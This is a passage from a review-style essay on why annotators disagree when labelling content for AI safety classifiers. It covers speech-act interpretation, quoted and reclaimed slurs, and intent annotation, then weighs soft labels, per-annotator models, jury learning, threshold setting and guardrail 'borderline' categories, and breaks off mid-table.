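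Sandri and colleagues found that subjectivity was the main source of disagreement about offensive language, but some of that apparent subjectivity may be disagreement about force. An annotator who hears a threat where others hear a joke can look like someone with stricter standards. The two sources can also interact, because an annotator's experience can affect the verdict by affecting which act they hear. Someone whose family was once driven out of a town, for example, may be quicker to hear the forum post as a call.

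### How well people agree on acts

The researchers who sorted chatbots' treatment advice found it hard to agree on which replies were recommendations. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) offers another test, using indirect questions. It pairs everyday questions with short descriptions of a situation and five possible meanings. In one item, a timid guest asks a host who is sitting beside an open window, "Don't you feel cold?" The options include a request to close the window, an offer to turn on the heater and a plain question. GPT-4o wrote the situations, which were intended to make only one meaning correct.

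Five people judged each item, and at least four of them chose the same meaning on 80.8% of items. If every annotator independently chose the favoured meaning with the same probability *q*, at least four would agree on it with probability 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵, which equals 0.808 when *q* is about 0.84. People agreed fairly well, but roughly one choice in six would still have differed from the favoured one, even with a description written to settle the meaning. Guardrail annotators rarely get such a description, though they also have fewer options.

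Arai and Ren report less agreement on directives and commissives than on rhetorical comments and insults, where it approached 90%. The figures compare the annotators' consensus with the meaning GPT-4o's description of each situation was supposed to convey. When four of five readers agree on a different meaning, GPT-4o may have described the situation badly, so the lower agreement may not mean that directives are especially hard to recognise.

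The language models tested tended to interpret remarks as harsher acts than people did. When an older sibling confidently asked a younger one who was struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?", people took it as an offer of help. A model interpreted the question as "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." A model with a tendency like this could label training data for guardrails consistently, but with labels that most people would reject.

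In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three annotators per language labelled Reddit comments in six languages and could see the preceding conversation. They agreed more on a question close to a verdict, whether a comment might be toxic or negative towards someone, than on a question about an act, whether the comment was a reasoned reply that offered an alternative to the previous one. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.42 for the first question and 0.19 for the second, although differences in how common the labels were may explain part of the gap.

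Schouten and colleagues also examined why annotators disagreed about 47 English comments. The annotators reviewed their own answers and classified each difference as an error, a set of answers that were all correct, a consequence of an earlier answer, a difference in perspective, or none of these. Before the review, they gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted compatible answers, the lowest figure was 72%. Most remaining differences came from interpreting the comment differently, and the annotators usually considered each other's interpretations valid.

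Schouten and colleagues chose comments that the annotators had already agreed had a toxic implication, so their analysis doesn't show that interpretation causes conflicting verdicts. It does show that annotators can reach the same verdict while interpreting a comment differently, so a study that looked only at conflicting verdicts would miss some disagreement about meaning. The analysis covered who a comment was about and what it implied about them, but not whether the writer believed, wanted or intended it, so in Searle's terms it was mostly about content and not force.

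### Quoted and endorsed hate speech

People who argue against hate speech often repeat it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could tell a text that makes a hateful or false claim from one that rebuts it, often in the same words. In one pair, the first text says that Jews are born greedy, and the second says that this charge comes from medieval stereotypes.

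GPT-4 misclassified mention as use in 20% of the rebuttals to hate speech and 23% of the rebuttals to misinformation. In a separate task, it labelled each text according to whether the text was itself hateful or false. Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the rebuttals it had misclassified as uses, but only 4.5% of those it had correctly classified as mentions. Two versions of GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern.

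This is the right kind of comparison for finding out how much misreading the act contributes to wrong verdicts, but it doesn't prove causation by itself, since a confusingly written rebuttal could cause both errors. Gligorić and colleagues also found that prompts that taught the distinction reduced the models' errors, which makes a causal link more plausible. The models still gave the wrong verdict on 4.5% of the mentions they recognised, so misreading the act wasn't the only problem. These models are now old, and human annotators may make these mistakes at a different rate.

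Mentions may also be too rare to affect overall figures much, even if identifying them can matter a great deal for individual posts. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) measured high toxicity in replies that opposed hate speech and tested the suspicion that quotations were responsible. Deleting block quotes and replacing common slurs with "person" barely changed the average toxicity score. However, this method would miss hateful claims that people repeat without quotation marks or slurs, like most of those in Gligorić and colleagues' examples.

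### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use a slur against that group to express pride or friendship. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), members of the LGBTQIA+ community, Black people and women each labelled 100 posts containing a slur against their own group, with six to nine annotators per slur. They judged the act by saying whether the use was derogatory, whether it was reclaimed and whom it targeted. They also gave a verdict on whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first supposing that its author belonged to the group and then that the author did not.

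The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for these questions.

| Question | Anti-gay slur | Slur against women | Anti-Black slur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Is it reclaimed, and in what way? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Whom does it target? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Report it, if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

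Agreement was low throughout, even though the researchers chose texts that an automated toxicity classifier had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic. The identity of the post's author does not explain all of the disagreement, since annotators still disagreed about reporting when they were told to assume the author belonged to a particular group.

If every annotator reported exactly the posts they considered derogatory, the alphas for reporting would equal those for derogation. The reporting alphas are lower for all three slurs, which suggests that annotators who agree about the act can still disagree about what a moderator should do. But the differences are mostly small, and the value of −0.06 may partly reflect prevalence, if nearly everyone would report nearly every post by an outsider.

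Chance and colleagues also looked for features that predicted reporting. The author's assumed group, whether the annotator considered the use derogatory, and whether the slur was aimed at the author were all prominent predictors. When annotators considered a use derogatory, the author's group tended to make little difference to whether they reported it. This is consistent with the act mattering more than the speaker's identity, but the sample was too small for statistically significant results.

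Some disagreements were about what the words meant or referred to, rather than the act performed or the verdict. Austin would have assigned meaning and reference to the locutionary act. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. In other posts, an anti-gay slur was British slang for cigarettes.

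*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models on the same 300 posts, and none reliably matched the annotators' judgements about reclamation. Four were built for moderation. Some of these return only a safety verdict, so Chance and Chang counted "unsafe" as "derogatory". This makes the models comparable, but it treats a safety verdict as a judgement about the act. Llama Guard 3 could recognise a friendly use of a slur and still flag the post for sexual content, and the audit would count that as a misreading of the slur.

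### What people are trying to achieve

In a larger project, *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to write down their interpretation before giving a verdict. They built their dataset, AIMS, from WildGuardMix, an existing collection of prompts for training guardrails. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of WildGuardMix's English training prompts, applied them to the rest, and kept the prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. WildGuardMix labels about 70% of the selected prompts as adversarial, meaning that they are written to disguise what the user wants.

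Six students wrote one sentence about each user's intent and rated the prompt as completely safe, uncertain but safe, uncertain but harmful, or completely harmful. The final dataset has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts, 225 of which received more than one annotation. After Ferrao and colleagues merged the ratings into safe and harmful, Cohen's kappa was 0.55. They say most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings rather than between safe and harmful, but the two uncertain ratings are neighbours, and one counts as safe and the other as harmful. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 means that about 22% of pairs of annotations disagreed on whether the prompt was safe or harmful.

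The students' binary labels differed from WildGuardMix's on 27.5% of prompts. On 15.2% of all prompts, the students chose harmful and WildGuardMix chose safe, and on 12.3% it was the reverse. Replacing one annotator with another would account for much of this difference, because 1,050 of the prompts had only one student annotation and two students would have disagreed with each other about 22% of the time. The 27.5% therefore does not show that more than a quarter of the original labels were wrong.

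Both figures also depend on how Ferrao and colleagues selected the prompts. Classifiers trained on WildGuardMix's labels were unsure about all of them, so the sample has more unclear prompts than a random one would, and probably more labelling mistakes. Suppose such prompts make up a tenth of a larger collection, and annotators agree on 98% of the rest. Overall agreement would then be about 96%, and kappa would be about 0.92 if the two labels were equally common. The kappa of 0.55 measures agreement on hard prompts and is little help in estimating how common they are.

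Written intents improved classifiers. With the same prompts and training method, a classifier trained on WildGuardMix's labels had an average F1 of 0.800, compared with 0.811 for one trained on the students' labels and 0.822 for one trained on both the students' labels and their written intents. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, Ferrao and colleagues rewarded one classifier for correct labels and another for correct labels and faithful descriptions of the user's intent. Across five benchmarks, the first scored 0.818 and the second 0.836. The best dedicated guardrail they tested scored 0.809.

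Another method gave less consistent results. Ferrao and colleagues trained a classifier to prefer the students' intents to mistaken ones and report that this raised its F1 from 0.792 to as much as 0.812. But when they repeated the training with ten sets of mistaken intents, the method made almost no difference on average, with a mean F1 of 0.795 for one version and 0.786 for the other.

These results are about intent, which is different from force. One prompt asks, "What is an insult for someone with a hairy back?" An annotator described the intent as "Get ways to insult someone" and rated the prompt completely harmful. Another annotator might think the user wanted to write a joke, but both would recognize the prompt as a question. Five language models were also almost evenly split over the safety of a reply to "How do I make a floor slippery?", one of Oesterling and colleagues' examples.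 The user could be planning to film a scene or to injure someone, but is asking for information in both cases.

Most prompts to a chatbot are directives, so their force is rarely in doubt. Ferrao and colleagues told annotators to state what output the user wanted, without describing the prompt's disguise or guessing at motives that the text didn't support. In the notation !(*q*), the annotators were mostly writing out *q*, the thing requested. Their sentences help a classifier identify a request hidden in a fictional story, but don't help much with the ibuprofen reply, where the content is clear and the dispute is about whether the assistant recommended anything.

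People can also disagree about whether two descriptions give the same intent. To check the model used to judge intents during training, a domain expert and a second person compared 100 of its candidate intents with the students' sentences. They agreed 80% of the time on whether a candidate was a bad match (kappa 0.60). The model's judgments matched the expert's 74% of the time (kappa 0.48).

Some of the classifiers' mistakes show that the same interpretation can lead to different verdicts. In several cases, two versions of a classifier described the user's intent in nearly the same words but gave opposite labels. The less accurate version had apparently reacted to alarming vocabulary in a harmless request. Human annotators could also react this way, and researchers who recorded only their verdicts might mistake the resulting disagreement for a difference in interpretation.

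### Separating the act from the verdict

The psychiatrists who rated mental health replies agreed poorly, possibly because their values differed rather than because they disagreed about which speech act a reply performed. Jafari and colleagues say the disagreement over suicide and self-harm replies is "likely reflecting" different tolerances for risk and different views on how directive a chatbot should be, but they did not test this. Two psychiatrists can agree that a reply tells the user to call a crisis line and disagree about whether a chatbot should give such a firm instruction.

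To measure how much of the disagreement concerns the act, researchers could have the same people identify the act and give a verdict on each item. Suppose ten annotators each label the same 200 replies and posts, which gives 45 pairs of annotators per item. The policy should permit one act and prohibit a similar one, so that the act can change the verdict. Annotators would answer a separate yes-or-no question about each act, since one utterance may count as several, and could also say that the act is unsettled. They would then say whether the item breaks the policy and, separately, how much harm they expect from it.

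Let *D* be the share of pairs whose verdicts differ, and let *m* be the share of pairs who gave the same answers about the act. Then

*D* = *m* × *D*(same act) + (1 − *m*) × *D*(different act).

*D*(same act) is how much annotators still disagree about the verdict when they agree about the act. The table gives two invented results in which 60% of pairs agree about the act and 34% disagree about the verdict.

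| Invented result | Verdicts differ, all pairs | Verdicts differ, different act | Verdicts differ, same act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act matters a lot | 34% | 70% | 10% |
| The act matters little | 34% | 40% | 30% |

The agreement coefficients discussed earlier use only the verdicts, so any of them could be identical in these two cases. Yet getting annotators to agree about the act might remove most of the disagreement in the first case and would remove very little in the second.

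Researchers would need to compare pairs of annotators within each item, because easy items, on which people agree about everything, would otherwise make the act look more important than it is. They should also ask some annotators for the verdict before the questions about the act, in case answering one changes the other. If every annotator labeled a few items twice, researchers could see how much disagreement comes from slips.

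Researchers could use existing data for a first attempt at measuring how much of the disagreement concerns the act performed. Chance and colleagues' annotators answered questions about derogation and reporting for the same posts, so researchers could check how often annotators who agreed that a use was derogatory disagreed about reporting it. The AIMS prompts with several annotations would allow a similar analysis for intent.

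Even a strong association would not show which judgment influenced the other. Someone who finds the forum post repugnant may decide that it should come down and then justify that decision by describing the post as a call. A second experiment could address this by keeping the post the same and changing its context, as Arai and Ren did with their questions. One group of annotators would see the post alone. A second would also see a later message from its author, "I'm asking all of you to write to the council", and a third would instead see "I'm not asking anyone to do anything, that's just how I feel". A fourth would see the post with a message of similar length about the weather.

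If force causes much of the disagreement, verdicts within the second and third groups should be more uniform than within the other two, and the second group's verdicts should mostly be the opposite of the third's. If all four groups remain about equally divided, the annotators probably disagree about the policy or about what is harmful. The added messages could also affect how much harm people expect, since a request to write to the council makes exclusion more likely. The separate harm ratings would help researchers detect this effect but not rule it out entirely.

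## Training classifiers on soft labels and on individual annotators

Suppose five annotators label the reply "Ibuprofen is a common treatment for headaches", which is milder than the reply that names a 400 mg dose. If two of them still take it as a recommendation and mark it unsafe, the majority label is "safe", and training a classifier on that label discards the two objections. Perspectivism is the view that developers should keep and model annotators' differing judgements instead of merging them into a single label. A perspectivist would train the classifier on the 40% share of annotators who chose "unsafe", or on each annotator's labels separately.

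### Weak and strong perspectivism

Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect several judgements of each item and then reduce them to one label, usually by a vote. Even a meeting counts as weak perspectivism if every expert can give an opinion before the group decides. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels when they train or evaluate a classifier.

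The dataset in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* resembles the weak form, since people decided the label when three language models disagreed. A classifier trained on the final labels gets no information about which items were in dispute.

Weak perspectivists can also weight the votes. *Beyond Consensus* traces this approach to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which estimates each item's true label and each annotator's error rate together. The method gives less weight to annotators who often differ from the estimated truth. This works well if those annotators are careless. But if two of five annotators consistently interpret a certain kind of reply as information, the method may treat their interpretation as a tendency to miss violations.

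*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people judge political images, also links the two forms to different views of truth. On its account, weak perspectivists assume that a correct answer exists and that some annotators come closer to it, while strong perspectivists think several valid answers can coexist. But a developer can keep every label without being a strong perspectivist. A developer who thinks the speaker's intention determines whether a reply is a recommendation can still treat the 40% as a probability and train on it.

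### The soft-label loss

Let *q* be the share of annotators who call an item unsafe and *f* the score that the classifier gives it. The soft-label loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

*L* = −[*q* log *f* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *f*)].

The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the classifier's score *f* is (*f* − *q*) / (*f*(1 − *f*)), where *q* is the share of annotators who call the reply unsafe. The slope is zero when *f* = *q*, so if 40% of annotators call a reply unsafe, training pushes its score towards 0.4. A majority label would replace that 0.4 with 0, so the loss would become −log(1 − *f*) and keep shrinking as the score approaches 0.

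A developer can get the same result without soft labels by training on every individual label. If *k* of *n* annotators say "unsafe", the losses for that item add up to

−[*k* log *f* + (*n* − *k*) log(1 − *f*)],

which is *n* times the soft-label loss with *q* = *k*/*n*. Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum, so the best score is still *k*/*n*. (If items have different numbers of annotators, the developer has to divide by *n* to stop the items with more labels from counting for more.) Another option is to draw one annotator's label at random each time the classifier sees the item. The loss then varies from draw to draw, but its expected value is the soft-label loss, as Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins*. Any advantage over majority labels must therefore come mainly from keeping the minority's votes, whichever format the developer uses.

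Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this on 10,000 small photographs that people had sorted into ten classes. They measured how well each classifier predicted the distribution of people's labels, using a loss where lower is better. The loss was 0.510 with soft labels, 0.505 with randomly drawn labels and 0.728 with majority labels. Accuracy against a single label hardly changed, at about 87% for the first two and 86% for majority labels. With only five votes per photograph, randomly drawn labels gave a slightly lower loss than soft labels (0.560 compared with 0.586). The experiment didn't include text, so it mainly confirms the mathematics.

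*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that training a classifier on a single label gives it the wrong target, because the classifier already outputs a distribution over labels. This is a good argument if developers want to know how people's labels would divide, but if they want to know whether a text breaks the policy, the distribution is only as good a target as the annotators' judgement.

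*Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) compared soft and majority labels on hate speech, abusive messages, irony and the stance of news articles. Soft labels brought the predictions of both language models closer to the distribution of human labels on all four tasks. The effect on verdicts was less consistent. On hate speech, one model's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for each class, rose from 48.6 with majority labels to 72.3 with soft labels. But always answering "not hate" would score about 48, so the majority-label version had learned almost nothing and was easy to beat. On abusive messages, the same model's macro-F1 fell from 61.2 with majority labels to 49.0 with soft labels.

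### Setting the threshold

Soft labels are most useful when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. An operator might decide that letting a harmful text through is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If the score *f* is the probability that a text is harmful, the expected loss is 9*f* for allowing the text and 1 − *f* for blocking it. Blocking is better when 9*f* > 1 − *f*, so the threshold is *f* = 0.1.

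If 40% of annotators call a reply unsafe, a classifier that has learned the soft label gives it a score of about 0.4, and one that has learned the majority label gives it a score near 0. An operator who considers passing an unsafe reply worse than blocking a safe one might block everything that scores above a low threshold, such as 0.3. The reply would then be blocked with the first classifier and pass with the second. If the operator considered the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5 and the reply would pass with both classifiers.

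Majority labels don't always lower the score that much, because a classifier learns from many similar items and small panels often reach different verdicts on them. If 40% of all annotators would call each of these items unsafe, the majority of a three-person panel will say "unsafe" on about 35% of them. A classifier that can't tell the items apart should learn a score of about 0.35, which is above the threshold. The table shows how this changes with panel size. It also gives the standard error of the observed share, √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), which is how far the share typically differs from 40% by chance.

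| Annotators per item | Items that the majority calls unsafe | Standard error of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 0.28 |
| 11 | 25% | 0.15 |
| 101 | 2% | 0.05 |

Majority voting removes more of the minority's concern from the training data as panels get larger. With 101 annotators per item, the classifier would learn a score of about 0.02 and the reply would pass.

Soft labels have the opposite problem, because they are least accurate with small panels. Three annotators can't produce a share of 0.4. They have a 22% chance of all calling the reply safe, which gives a soft label of 0, and a 6% chance of all calling it unsafe. Training averages out much of this error if the dataset has many similar items. The error remains a problem for unusual texts and for anyone checking the classifier's score for a particular text.

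### Predicting individual annotators

A soft label doesn't record who objected. If annotators 1 and 2 object to one kind of reply and annotators 3 and 4 object to another, both kinds get a soft label of 0.4 from a panel of five. A model with annotator-specific heads keeps this information:

1. A shared encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, *h*.
2. Each annotator *j* has a small final layer, called a head, which turns *h* into the probability that this annotator would call the text unsafe.
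3. During training, each label adjusts the shared encoder and the head of the annotator who gave it, but not the other heads.
4. For a new text, every head makes a prediction. The developer can average the predictions, take a vote or look at them separately.

A model like this can exceed the accuracy ceiling calculated earlier, which assumed one verdict for everyone, but only when its input identifies the annotator whose label it is predicting. The people who use an AI assistant are rarely the annotators who labelled its guardrail's training data.

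Separate heads also need many labels from each annotator. When thousands of people have each labelled only a few items, developers can instead represent each person by a short list of numbers (an embedding) and train a single layer to predict a label from *h* and the embedding. *Beyond Consensus* notes that this scales much better.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) also lets a developer choose explicitly whose predicted votes count. It starts with a dataset that records who gave each label and some of that person's characteristics. The developer decides how many jury seats go to people with particular characteristics. The system fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who fit, predicts how each would judge the text, and repeats this many times. It then averages the predicted judgements within each jury and takes the median of those averages as its verdict.

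Suppose 80% of the group targeted by the forum post "People like that should not be allowed in this town" would call it unsafe, compared with 30% of everyone else. On a jury of twelve with three seats for the targeted group, the expected share of "unsafe" votes is (3 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.3) / 12 = 0.425. With six seats, it is 0.55. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore allow the post with the first jury and block it with the second, while an operator with a threshold of 0.1 would block it with either.

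Demographic conditioning, a related method, gives the model an annotator's age, gender, ethnicity or similar details along with the text, so it can make predictions even for people who have labelled nothing. But a real difference between groups may not help to predict individuals' labels. If two groups are the same size, and 60% of one and 50% of the other call a text unsafe, guessing "unsafe" for everyone is right 55% of the time. Knowing each person's group doesn't improve that accuracy, because "unsafe" is still at least as good a guess as "safe" for both groups.

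The evidence for demographic conditioning is mixed. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues added demographic layers to a model with annotator-specific heads and found no significant improvement. Henderson and colleagues instead used comments that Reddit users had written elsewhere to predict how those users would judge someone's behaviour in a described situation. Accuracy was 71.4% with five comments on similar subjects and 67.1% with five random comments. About 70% of all the verdicts favoured the person who described the situation, so always predicting that verdict would have been almost as accurate as using the similar comments.

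### A competition in predicting disagreement

The Learning With Disagreements shared task is a recurring competition in which teams build models on the same datasets to predict how annotators will disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which had four datasets covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. Fifteen teams entered, and they could predict the distribution of labels for each item, each annotator's label, or both.

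None of the datasets was about safety, although an earlier edition had covered hate speech and misogyny. The irony task is the most relevant here, because people speaking ironically usually aren't asserting the literal meaning of their words. It used 18,778 exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, and about five annotators labeled each exchange. The best model's predicted share of "ironic" labels was off by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.26 for a baseline that gave every exchange the same distribution.

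Some of that error was unavoidable. If 30% of people would call a reply ironic, a model that predicted exactly 0.3 would still be off by about 0.17 on average, because the share of five annotators who call it ironic varies by chance. The winning model may therefore have been closer to the best possible result than its error suggests.

Predicting individual annotators' labels was harder. On the irony dataset, the best model got 28.9% of these labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most common label. No other team did significantly better than the baseline. Across all four datasets, the baseline ranked fifth of eleven entries.

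The gains were much larger on the paraphrase and sentence-inference datasets, where the same four people annotated every item. The best model's error on paraphrases was 0.080, compared with 0.362 for the baseline. But the best models also used explanations the annotators had written, so their success may depend partly on information that guardrails don't normally have.

Examples of an annotator's earlier labels generally helped more than demographic details. The winning team found that these examples greatly improved its results and that demographics made almost no difference. Another team, however, got better results from a smaller model when it included annotators' nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test data was also in the training data, so the competition didn't show how well any of these methods would work for new annotators.

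### Which annotators the models predict well

Developers might adopt these methods to represent people whom the majority usually outvotes. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (October 2026), Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether the methods achieve this. They trained 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets with yes-or-no labels or ratings, and measured the error for each annotator. They checked whether the error was larger for annotators who often disagreed with others, or for those who had labelled fewer items.

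Lowmanstone and colleagues found that annotators who disagreed more were harder to predict. The average squared error, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible, rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation increase in disagreement (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). For yes-or-no labels, a model that always predicted 0.5 would have a squared error of 0.25, so the effect is modest but not trivial. The effect remained when they left out any one family of algorithms. They found that the number of items an annotator had labelled had no significant effect on the error.

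Lowmanstone and colleagues interpret this as evidence that existing algorithms favour people with popular opinions. That may be right, but careless annotators also disagree with others more often, and no algorithm could predict their slips. Having annotators label some items twice would help distinguish consistent dissenters from careless ones. The algorithms received no demographic details, so the study doesn't show whether jury learning, which uses them, has the same weakness.

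### Contested and unanimous comments

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) is the closest of these studies to a guardrail. It covers sexism in 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments, written in the Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan dialects. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in their dialect. They were unanimous on 66% of comments and split two to one on the rest.

Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two language models in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with one head per annotator. They tested each model on the three dialects separately and together, which gave eight comparisons for each method. The table gives averages for the tests on separate dialects. The last column shows how far the predicted share of "sexist" labels was from the actual share.

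| Training method | Macro-F1 against the majority | Average error in the share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.751 | 0.25 |
| Soft labels | 0.751 | 0.24 |
| One head per annotator | 0.755 | 0.24 |

Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments in seven of the eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six, a trade-off that the averages don't show. This is probably because soft labels made the predictions less extreme in general. Suppose that a model trained on majority labels gives two comments a score of 0.9, and one trained on soft labels gives both 0.75. If two of three annotators called the first comment sexist, the soft-label model is off by 0.08 and the majority-label model by 0.23. If all three called the second comment sexist, the soft-label model is off by 0.25 and the majority-label model by 0.1.

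The same shift could cause an operator with a low threshold to block harmless comments. If soft labels raise the score of a comment that everyone considers harmless from 0.05 to 0.15, a threshold of 0.1 now blocks it. Bazaid and Zubiaga used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, so they didn't measure how often this would happen.

None of the models reliably identified which comments were contested. The researchers ranked comments by how close their scores were to 0.5, then calculated the chance that a random contested comment ranked above a random unanimous one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The trained Arabic models reached 0.58 to 0.67, and a much simpler model that used only word frequencies reached 0.59 to 0.60.

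Small panels may explain part of this failure. If 20% of native speakers would call a comment sexist, a panel of three splits on it 48% of the time. If 40% would, the panel is still unanimous 28% of the time. A model that predicted exactly how divided the population was would therefore often be wrong about whether these three annotators had split.

### Middle categories in guardrails

A search of preprints posted since the start of 2025 found no guardrail classifier for AI assistants that was trained on the distribution of human labels. The search could easily have missed an example, and companies don't publish all their methods. Some guardrails have a category between safe and unsafe, but the two described here build it from disagreement among models.

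Qwen3Guard's "controversial" texts are those that a strict model and a loose model labelled differently. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the developers trained each pair of models on one half of the data and used it to label the other half, so no model labelled its own training texts. They then used a larger model to correct labels across the dataset. The report is inconsistent about how they made the strict model. It says that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, but also that the strict model was trained on extra safe examples.

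The category seems to affect prompts much more than replies. For the smallest Qwen3Guard model, switching between strict and loose mode changed the F1 score by up to 14 points on prompt benchmarks, but by at most 2.4 points on reply benchmarks. The report doesn't explain why. The models may rarely give replies conflicting labels, or the benchmarks may contain few borderline replies.

In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) created a "borderline" class for a guardrail from the Chinese company Ant Group. They gathered about 1.9 million examples from existing datasets and had the language model GLM-5.1 relabel each one. They kept the examples whose new label matched the original and ran GLM-5.1 three more times on the rest. If all three runs agreed on a new label, experts checked it. If the runs split two to one, they labeled the example borderline.

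Borderline examples make up 5.5% of the final dataset because Liu and colleagues aimed for about 5% when they balanced the data. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often safety judgements are uncertain.

When Liu and colleagues included written reasoning in the training data for every borderline example and half of the others, the average F1 score was 0.860, compared with 0.840 when they included it for a random half of all examples and 0.856 when they included none. Written reasoning therefore seems to help on the borderline examples, where the model was inconsistent, although the differences are small.

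People may not disagree about those examples. Three runs of one model differ because of random choices in generating text, while people can differ because of their experience, their values or how they interpret a remark. Suppose 40% of people would call a reply unsafe but GLM-5.1 does so only 1% of the time. Three runs would then split on about 3% of such replies. Most would never reach that stage, because GLM-5.1's first label would match an original label of "safe". Qwen3Guard's method could also miss them if its strict and loose models both confidently marked them safe.

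In the Arabic study, Bazaid and Zubiaga asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra how many of the three annotators would call each comment sexist, and averaged its answers over three runs. On most of the test sets, its uncertainty identified contested comments no better than the word-frequency model did. It also flagged many comments giving religious advice on women's modesty that all three annotators had considered acceptable. More runs would probably have repeated that mistake.

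### Objections to keeping the disagreement

A soft label combines different kinds of disagreement in one number. If forty per cent of annotators call "Ibuprofen is a common treatment for headaches" unsafe, some may have taken it as a recommendation, some may think chatbots shouldn't discuss medicines at all, and some may have misread it.

Annotators' mistakes matter most when the threshold is low. *Beyond Consensus* cites a study in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. For yes-or-no labels, this implies that about 15% are mistakes, meaning that they differ from the annotator's settled view. If the same were true of a text that everyone considers safe, its soft label would average 0.15 and a threshold of 0.1 would block it. People probably make fewer mistakes on clear cases. The Arabic annotators repeated their earlier verdicts 93.4% of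 the time, which implies a mistake rate of only about 3%. Developers should measure their own annotators' mistake rate before using a low threshold.

Perspectivists can reply that a majority label combines the same causes of disagreement and also hides how annotators split. Annotator-specific heads can also help separate lasting differences between annotators from random errors. But like the annotator policy models described earlier, they can't distinguish an annotator who applies a stricter standard from one who reads the text differently.

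Another objection is that soft labels depend on who is chosen to annotate. The three Moroccan annotators in the Arabic study labelled between 33% and 55% of the same comments sexist, so replacing one of them could noticeably change the soft labels. All nine annotators were aged 20 to 31, and each group of three had two men and one woman, so it would be a mistake to treat a group's split as the opinion of a whole country.

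Majority voting also depends on the choice of annotators. Jury learning at least makes that choice explicit, but it doesn't determine which choice is right. If a post targets some residents, a town council might reasonably give them more than their proportional share of jury seats, because they would bear the consequences of exclusion. It might also refuse seats to people who support excluding those residents, even though their interpretation of the post is a real perspective. These decisions depend on whom the policy should protect, so measuring how well a model predicts labels can't settle them.

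Finally, a classifier may give a text a score of 0.4, meaning that it expects 40% of annotators to consider the text unsafe, but the operator still has to block it or let it through. If the operator blocks it, the judgment of the 60% who considered it safe has no effect. Perspectivists can answer that the score lets different operators make different decisions about the same text. A children's service could block texts that score above 0.1, and a forum for adults could block only those above 0.5. People could also choose their own thresholds for insults they don't want to see, though this wouldn't work for bomb-making instructions, which endanger others besides the person who wants them.

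An operator can also send uncertain texts to a human reviewer. If the loss is 1 for a wrong block, 9 for a missed harm and 0.3 for a review, a reply with a score of 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.6 if the operator blocks it and 0.3 if a reviewer decides. This calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right. On a contested item, a single reviewer, like any other annotator, has a 40% chance of calling the reply unsafe.

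## Writing more detailed category definitions

A developer can try to prevent disagreement between annotators, instead of modelling it, by writing a definition precise enough that annotators no longer have to decide for themselves what counts as a recommendation or a threat.

### Asking for a view or for the application of a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which invites annotators to give their own views as in a survey, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one view that the developer has written down. Disagreement on a descriptive task may reflect a real difference in belief, but on a prescriptive task it means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate.

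A guardrail that enforces a policy seems to need prescriptive labels, because the operator wants to know whether a text breaks the policy, not how many people object to it. Descriptive labels can still help the policy's writers, for example by showing which remarks people find threatening.

Röttger and colleagues compared the approaches by dividing 60 annotators into three groups and asking each group to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

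| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
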